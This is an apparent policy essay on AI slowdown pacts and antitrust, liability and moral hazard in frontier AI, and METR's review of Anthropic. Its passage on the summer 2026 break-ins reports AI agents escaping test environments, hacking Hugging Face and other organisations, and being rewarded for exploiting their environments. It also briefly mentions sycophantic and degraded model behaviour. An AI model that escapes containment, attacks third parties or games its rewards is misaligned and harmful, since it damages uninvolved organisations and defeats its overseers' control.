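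Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might be more lenient towards a pause that followed a failed safety test, since it would largely prevent harm to people outside the market. But few company lawyers would want to be the first to test this, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

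Felstead applies the law to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the problem was fixed. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. It is higher if each signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, and highest if the developers sign an agreement with one another. The commitments and checks that would make a pause effective are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

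On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat the essay as an offer and Altman's public reply as acceptance. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and it does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That shows the companies were cooperating, but a court would still need to find that they had agreed to restrain competition, and working together on safety tests alone would not be enough.

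The companies can do a good deal without a new law. Each can legally slow down on its own. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all, because American courts generally protect petitions to the government even when the petitioners want less competition. And they can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

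Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting antitrust agencies weigh competition against safety at all, because they lack the expertise and doing so could lead them to weigh competition against many other social and economic goals.

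An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where they all sell their products. Until 2004, the European Commission approved individual agreements in advance, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Companies now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions in the EU treaty. It must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but its only lenient guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

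### The exemption

Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold certain safety conversations without breaking the law. The government would not have to take part, although he thought its mediation would help. A bill already before Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further. Introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, it would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks or agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. The listed risks include foreign theft of models, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and self-improvement that could lead to any of these. Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that supporters also tried to pass the exemption as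 part of annual defence legislation.

Supporters of the bill say legal uncertainty already blocks useful work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who advised the bill's sponsors, describes how American developers struggle to cooperate against distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter the practice. Business review letters often take months, and official guidance does not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Congress solved a similar problem in 2015 by protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks.

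That precedent supports the bill's first half much better than its second. A company can usually tell a competitor about an attack without limiting competition between them, but an agreement to delay a product limits it.

The bill does contain safeguards. Companies must notify the Justice Department before jointly delaying or limiting anything. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. This would be hard to judge, because a slowdown could also save them a lot of money. If OpenAI spends $25 billion a year on compute for research, cutting that by a third under an agreement would save it over $8 billion a year. A court would have to decide whether the saving was a purpose of the agreement or a side effect.

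The bill has three larger gaps for anyone worried about concentrated power. The companies must give notice but do not need permission. Their notice stays secret, so smaller competitors and the public might not learn that an agreement exists. And if the companies meet the good-faith test, the Justice Department can block the agreement only by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks, not just that it would harm competition. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal, but the bill's explicit ban on them applies only to the half about sharing information.

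Three changes would fix much of this: publishing the notices with sensitive details removed, setting an expiry date, and requiring approval for anything longer than a few weeks. Felstead prefers a law that orders developers to stop at defined danger points, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also leave the decision with elected legislators, who answer to people outside the industry.

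### Whose interests would a slowdown serve?

In October, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They want structured safety talks under existing law until Washington provides better leadership. An exemption could benefit the companies by letting them stop an expensive race, keep selling their current products and exclude outsiders from the negotiations. In an NPR report, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) describes the related complaint that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many smaller firms are trying to catch up.

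The Trump administration has made the same accusation, calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for safety rules and an antitrust exemption together. But a company that wants everyone to slow down might reasonably ask for both, since Congress may take years to pass a law and an exemption would let companies cooperate in the meantime.

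The administration has been less worried about concentration in general. In March, a White House economic adviser said that it did not seem to be a problem because at least five frontier developers kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If the public depends on that rivalry for protection, an agreement among those developers deserves particular suspicion.

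Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to letting the industry oversee itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn similar salaries from people invested in the company are not independent, and that those who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

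The essay that Karpf criticises already proposed that governments require evaluators at every frontier company, and the law Amodei outlined in November would also let the government block dangerous models. Such a law would give the evaluators' findings legal force, but it would not solve the problem of pay. A levy on developers could fund a public body that hired the evaluators, and a waiting period could stop them from joining a company they had recently inspected.

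Amodei can answer the charge of self-interest by citing the revenue and lead he says Anthropic has given up. He has also asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to an analysis in Lawfare. In July, critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei (2026) replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

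These replies make a deliberate plot less likely, but a sincere proposal can still protect the people who make it. Amodei himself argued in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That gives a company that fears being overtaken a reason to join, but its smaller competitors object to coordination because it would preserve that advantage, and Amodei's argument is close to an admission that it would.

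A lasting cartel would be hard to organise, though. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to join an AI version of OPEC, the group of oil exporters that limits production to keep prices up. If Meta kept developing at full speed, the other companies would lose customers by holding back. This makes an abusive agreement less likely to last, but it would also undermine an honest safety agreement.

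### Slowing the leaders without blocking followers

A slowdown's effect on smaller companies depends on which developers it slows. Suppose the leader's best model is 8 points ahead of a follower's on Epoch AI's index, and both improve by 14 points a year. The leader's lead, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, is then about 7 months. The table compares four rules after one year.

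| Rule | Gap in capability | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 points | 7 months |
| Everyone improves at half speed | 8 points | 14 months |
| Half speed only above the leader's starting level | 4 points | 7 months |
| Nobody may pass the leader's starting level | None | None |

If every company slows to half speed, the leader's 7-month lead doubles, which is what smaller companies fear. If the limit applies only above the leader's current level, the follower moves at full speed until it reaches that level, so the lead stays at 7 months but represents half as much capability. A fixed ceiling on capability removes the lead altogether, which helps to explain why leading companies might resist one.

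The follower would probably catch up more slowly than this. Some followers learn by distilling the leaders' models, so they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage of an American slowdown because it would also slow China. They define pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level, which would not restrict most smaller companies. Amodei's proposed law would also apply only at or near the frontier.

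The rule can still become a barrier when a company trying to catch up with the leaders reaches the threshold. Evaluators, security and paperwork might cost a small company almost as much as a large one, and the leaders' staff may have written the standards it has to meet. An agency could reduce these problems by publishing its tests, deciding applications by a deadline and paying part of a newcomer's evaluation costs. Even then, the rule would let more developers reach dangerous capabilities, and the added competition may make developers less careful.

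In *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), software engineer Jake Gold proposes slowing the leaders with a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Competitors could then sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it, leaving the leader less money to train the next one. But the law would exempt internal models, so a leading company could keep its best systems for its own use and sell only weaker ones, which would concentrate power further. The law would also force companies to publish weights that might help attackers.

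### Models that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that they give criminals the same tools as everyone else. A company that runs a closed model can monitor requests, block suspicious ones and suspend accounts. None of this works once an attacker has the weights. Just Security points out that training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection, because an attacker can cheaply train the refusals away. The developer also cannot recall the weights if testers later find a dangerous ability.

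CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

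The British agency also said that the attacks used no new methods, that AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for investing in defences, and the resold accounts show that unauthorised users can get access to closed models too. But many organisations do not follow good practice, and cheaper attacks will reach more of them. Future models may well also make new methods possible.

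Developers can give defenders a head start by first offering a new model only to trusted organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Open models with similar cyber skills tend to follow within months, so defenders have about that long to find and fix weaknesses. This is a reasonable compromise for software, but it does much less against biological weapons because people can't fix weaknesses in their bodies the way they can in software. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest for models that could substantially help someone make a pathogen, and weak for the great majority of others.

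Amodei's distinction between dangerous and harmless open models supports the same conclusion, but its effect depends heavily on who applies it. If a regulator requires safeguards that only a closed service can maintain, it will approve no powerful open model, even though no law bans them. A fairer test would measure the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with models they have downloaded. It should also count the benefits to defenders, including small organisations that cannot afford the best closed models.

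The United States also has to decide what to do about open models from China. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the growing use of these models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They called this growing use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

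This dependence is less severe than relying on a Chinese online service, because a Chinese developer cannot switch off or secretly alter a copy that runs on an American company's own servers. But the weights could contain flaws that are hard to detect, and users would still depend on the developer for the next version, so restrictions on sensitive uses make sense. A general ban would do much more harm. Unless good American open models were available, it would send many of these companies back to the few closed developers whose power worried Howard and Konwinski.

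## Do developers take risks that others pay for?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen urged Congress to make sure that the public, business customers and critical infrastructure do not bear most of the risks of frontier AI. Critics often call this problem moral hazard, a phrase they use for three separate complaints: developers could not pay for the worst harm they might do, outsiders cannot see how careful developers are, and nobody can correct a company with enough power. Each complaint needs its own evidence and remedy; compulsory insurance, for example, does little about a company too powerful to sue.

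### A company that cannot pay

Someone with $30,000 who risks causing $100,000 of damage has only $30,000 to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell worked out how this affects behaviour. One of his examples is an electricity company with $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may spend too little on safety.

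Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident. The accident would do harm *H*, and the company has assets *A*. If the law makes it pay for whatever harm it causes, the company chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*A*, *H*),

because it cannot pay more than it has. Society would want it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*. The two aims coincide if the company could pay for all the harm. If it couldn't, it stops spending too early, because it ignores the part of the harm that its assets would not cover.

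Take an illustrative case, with amounts in billions of dollars. Let *p* = 0.1 × e^(−*x*), so that the risk is 10 percent with no care at all and each extra $1 billion cuts it by 63 percent. Let *H* = 1,000 and *A* = 100. More care is worth buying as long as it reduces the expected payment by more than it costs. The slope of this curve equals the risk itself, so the company stops when *p* × min(*A*, *H*) = 1, or

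*p* = 1 ÷ min(*A*, *H*).

The best level of risk for society is 1 in 1,000, which requires spending $4.6 billion on care (ln 100 ≈ 4.6). The company spends only $2.3 billion (ln 10 ≈ 2.3) and stops at a risk of 1 in 100. It saves $2.3 billion, but the expected harm rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, and other people bear nine-tenths of that harm.

The numbers are invented, but the tenfold difference in risk does not depend on how effective care is. For any curve of this exponential shape, a company that spends something on care runs *H*/*A* times the risk society would choose.

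The company will also take on projects that it should leave alone. Care and expected payments together cost it $3.3 billion, so it goes ahead with any project that earns more than that, even though the full cost to everyone at that level of care is $12.3 billion.

Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars and could, in theory, pay for a disaster of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, and much of their value depends on investors' hopes for future profits. A catastrophe would wipe out much of that value just as victims filed their claims, so *A* is probably much lower than a valuation based on share price. The harm in the example is not far-fetched, since Amodei himself fears that a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No company's assets would be enough to cover extinction.

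### Courts and insurers

Sacks argues that product liability already disciplines developers. How well it does so depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell finds that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because due care frees it from liability. In the example, a company with $100 billion in assets would still be careless under negligence, because due care would cost it $4.6 billion and carelessness $3.3 billion. Due care becomes cheaper once the company has more than about $370 billion. Under strict liability, it would need the full $1 trillion before due care became cheaper.

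This advantage disappears if nobody knows what due care is, and frontier AI has no settled standard. A court could look at what other developers do, but it would not have to accept a low standard just because everyone shares it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, judges held tugboat owners liable for lost cargo because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs had them at the time.

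Victims must also find out who harmed them. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know whose model was responsible. A company that sees an even chance of escaping blame expects to pay only half as much, and it cuts its care accordingly:

| Expected payment after an accident | Spending on care | Risk chosen | Total expected cost to society |
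|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $5.6 billion |
| $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% | $12.3 billion |
| $50 billion | $1.6 billion | 2% | $21.6 billion |
| $10 billion or less | None | 10% | $100 billion |

Liability works better when an identifiable product harms one person. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his harmful thoughts and that OpenAI put speed and market share ahead of young people's safety. OpenAI could afford any likely damages in such a case, so the difficulty Shavell analysed does not arise.

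Insurance could in principle make a company face the whole expected harm, because a fair premium would include it. But a company with $100 billion can lose no more than that, so nine-tenths of the premium for $1 trillion of cover would pay for losses it would never bear. Unless it were unusually averse to risk, it would buy no cover. Insurers have also become wary. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said that figure was too high.

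A law could make insurance compulsory. If insurers can observe how careful a company is and set its premium accordingly, the company will take the right amount of care. If they can't, compulsory insurance can backfire, because a fully insured company gains nothing from being careful. In the example, the company would spend nothing on care, and the risk would return to 10 percent. The fair premium would then be $100 billion, which is everything the company has, so it would probably abandon the project.

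American nuclear operators have partly solved this problem. They own a mutual insurer that considers safety inspectors' ratings when it sets premiums. Embedded evaluators could give AI insurers similar information. But nobody could write a $1 trillion policy, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together hold less capital than that.

Shavell (2005) also examines a requirement that anyone who undertakes a dangerous activity own a minimum amount of assets. For frontier AI, this would favor the largest companies. A $1 trillion threshold would leave general AI to a few of them and exclude every startup, including careful ones. Making investors share the liability looks more promising. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have far more money than the developers they funded, and FTC staff found that their contracts gave them rights to information and consultation. Shavell's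 analysis suggests that shared liability reduces risk when the additional parties have assets to lose and some control over the company.

### Small fines and large rescues

Fines can fill some of the gap, because a government can impose them before a disaster happens. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

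OpenAI said that its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. At that rate it takes in $1 million every 26 minutes and $3 million in under 80 minutes. In the illustrative case, taking ideal care would cost the careless company $1.4 billion more in total, so a fine would have to be at least that large to deter carelessness, even if regulators caught it every time. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover. On revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, which is much closer to the amount needed.

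The comparison is a little unfair to the American laws, because their main purpose is to make companies disclose information. A $1 million fine may be enough to do that, especially if breaking the law would embarrass the company. But a developer that published a weak safety plan and followed it might owe nothing.

Public money could weaken the incentive further. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" might help finance the company's chips. She soon withdrew the word, Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. Such a guarantee would cover lenders' losses if OpenAI built too much, rather than harm from an AI accident, but it could still encourage the company to expand faster than private lenders thought wise.

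Altman also said that AI misuse could do harm on a scale that only a government could handle, though he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. He is probably right about the scale. After a large enough disaster, the government would pay for hospitals and repairs whether or not it had promised to, and developers know this. The United States wrote a similar arrangement into law for nuclear power in 1957. Operators jointly cover a serious accident up to a limit, now roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond it.

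### What Anthropic let outsiders see

Insurers, courts and regulators can respond to careless conduct only if somebody finds out about it. The best recent test of how much outsiders can learn is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

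The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

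Readers cannot check much of this themselves because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. That is a good safety reason, but a company would also want to keep such information from competitors, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Anthropic did let METR disclose that it had made redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it had removed, so readers at least have some idea of how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

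METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

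The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own safety policy makes a doubling the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged in a personal capacity that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The company's filing for its share sale had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

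METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey about the use of the company's models. But METR (2025) had judged the redactions in an earlier report justified on balance. In October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but redacted nothing.

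Anthropic has kept inviting the same critics back, which a company determined to hide its conduct would be unlikely to do. But it decided whom to admit and what the public could read, and a less open competitor can refuse to be investigated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises the company for allowing the investigation and wants Congress to subpoena the full report. That seems a sensible answer to the stated reason for the redactions, because officials could read the evidence in confidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

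### The break-ins of summer 2026

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the attack on Hugging Face as the first publicly verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish without human direction. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. The harm to Hugging Face was a clear externality, because OpenAI would have gained from a successful test and Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run it.

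The agents got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several of its credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. Axios reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the agents also broke into the assets of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to the Reuters timeline in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, the agents tried to leave their test environment on 9 July and attacked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI took about a week to realise what had happened, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In remarks published by Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he could not understand why leading developers did not examine their agents'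 activity logs, a check he called "101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's own investigation found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit.

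The attack harmed Hugging Face first. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, and the company brought in outside specialists. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. It used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million in compute. That is less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute every 18 hours in 2026.

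OpenAI could therefore easily afford the damage, so limited assets don't explain its carelessness. It may have thought an escape very unlikely, or given little thought to how one would affect others. The incident is much better evidence of poor monitoring than of a company risking damage it couldn't pay for.

OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. But *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) lists serious limits on that investigation. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the internal model mainly responsible. OpenAI restricted them to the attack, excluding the earlier escape, and about a tenth of the logs no longer existed. Kahn cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation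 in this way.

In a letter to Altman, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) added that independent researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had apparently left on an abandoned German website. The letter also quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, the public learned of the problem mainly because this attack had a victim that could detect it.

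Politicians responded quickly. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. A news report republished by the Office of Representative Lieu describes House bills that would let federal authorities halt models and require independent security audits of the most powerful ones.

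On 29 September, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and wants a court to stop them from hacking again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

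California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a larger case on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants it to change its practices and surrender any profits from risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines, but Bonta would first have to show which profits came from the risky conduct.

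Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In each, a Claude model entered an outside organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test, and one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The owners of those systems presumably bore the initial cost of checking and repairing them. Anthropic's decision to report the incidents itself counts in its favour, though it did so only after OpenAI's announcement had prompted people to look for such cases. British government testers brought a separate incident to light. Kahn reports that Anthropic paused its high-risk tests and some of its training, added programs to stop models that try to escape, and tightened its rules for outside testers.

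### Who can correct a powerful company?

Companies, like people, behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Customers leave, employees resign, journalists investigate and courts award damages. A company that no longer needs anyone's goodwill can ignore much of this pressure. Its leaders may also hear less bad news, because the people around them have more to lose by delivering it. Control of the company attracts people who want power, and anyone who cut corners to win it has a strong motive to believe that doing so was right. All of this can happen even if the founders had good intentions.

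This can undo the good effect of wealth in Shavell's model. If a company grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion, it can pay for all the harm in the example and should become ten times safer. But if its new influence means there is only a one-in-ten chance that it will have to pay, its expected payment is still $100 billion and it runs the same 1 percent risk as before.

OpenAI has shown how a formal check can fail. On 17 November 2023, its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. After nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, he got his job back within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him then left the board. The employees' threat was also a kind of check, and some of them may have been right that the board handled the dismissal badly. But they had a lot of money at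 stake in the company's success, so they were poorly placed to protect the public from the company.

Even so, the leading developers can still be corrected. Anthropic dropped its policy of silently giving some users worse answers after researchers complained, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Governments can also hurt these companies badly, sometimes for bad reasons. Kahn describes a federal judge's ruling that the Trump administration had unlawfully designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic had wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

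The complaint about lost correction is therefore a weak description of 2026, though it is stronger as a warning. It would apply most strongly to a company that had general AI when nobody else did. By then it might be too late to create checks on the company, because they would need its consent.

### Shared danger and honest mistakes

Altman and Amodei would bear only part of the loss if AI caused human extinction. They and their families would die too, so they are not risking only other people's lives, unlike the driver in the rental car, who loses nothing when the car gets scratched. But a founder might accept a 1 percent risk of death for a fortune and a place in history, just as many climbers attempt Everest even though about 1 percent of those who try die. If the danger is extinction, the same choice means 82 million expected deaths, mostly among people who would get neither the fortune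 nor the place in history.

Executives also bear much less of the harm from smaller catastrophes. If a swarm of AI agents shut down hospitals in a dozen countries, the people who trained it would probably survive.

Reputation gives developers another reason to be careful, particularly when they sell to banks and governments, but only if customers learn of a failure and know whom to blame. It also does not remove the limit in Shavell's model, because reputation is part of a company's value, and shareholders cannot lose more than that value. But a disaster at one company could damage the whole industry, which gives its competitors a reason to watch it. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded a body to inspect one another's plants. AI developers have a similar motive, though a competitor's unreleased model is harder to inspect than a reactor.

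Critics usually give too little weight to the objection that developers may be mistaken about the risk. Shavell's formula assumes that the company knows the true risk. Suppose a company has $1 trillion, intends to pay for any harm, and believes the danger is a tenth of what it really is. It will spend $2.3 billion on care and think it has reduced the risk to 0.1 percent, when the real figure is 1 percent. A company that knew the true risk but could pay for only a tenth of the harm would spend the same amount, so the two would look the same from outside.

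Honest mistakes about the danger also tend to lead to more risk-taking. If the five leading developers estimate the danger differently, the one with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to go ahead, even if all five are sincere and their average estimate is about right.

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this explanation. OpenAI had inadvertently rewarded bad behaviour when training its agents, and it had little to gain from letting them attack a company whose goodwill it needed. Anthropic thought its estimate of its own acceleration was more likely too high than too low. Its public wording is harder to excuse, because it gave readers less reason for concern than the private version did.

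Higher penalties would give a mistaken company a stronger reason to look for its errors, but they would not help much if everyone inside shared a wrong assumption. An investigator with full access and no stake in the next release is more likely to question that assumption.

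## Does competition make developers less careful?

A developer might cut corners for fear that a competitor would finish first, even if it knew exactly how likely a disaster was and would suffer the full effects of one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, so none of the danger comes from leaving outsiders to bear the losses.

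### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI under four rules:

1. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
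4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

A team without rivals would choose complete safety, because speed would gain it nothing. Competition therefore causes all the risk in the model.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a little less than *s* − *d*, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). It has no reason to race as long as

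*s* − *d* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of min(1, *d*/*e*).

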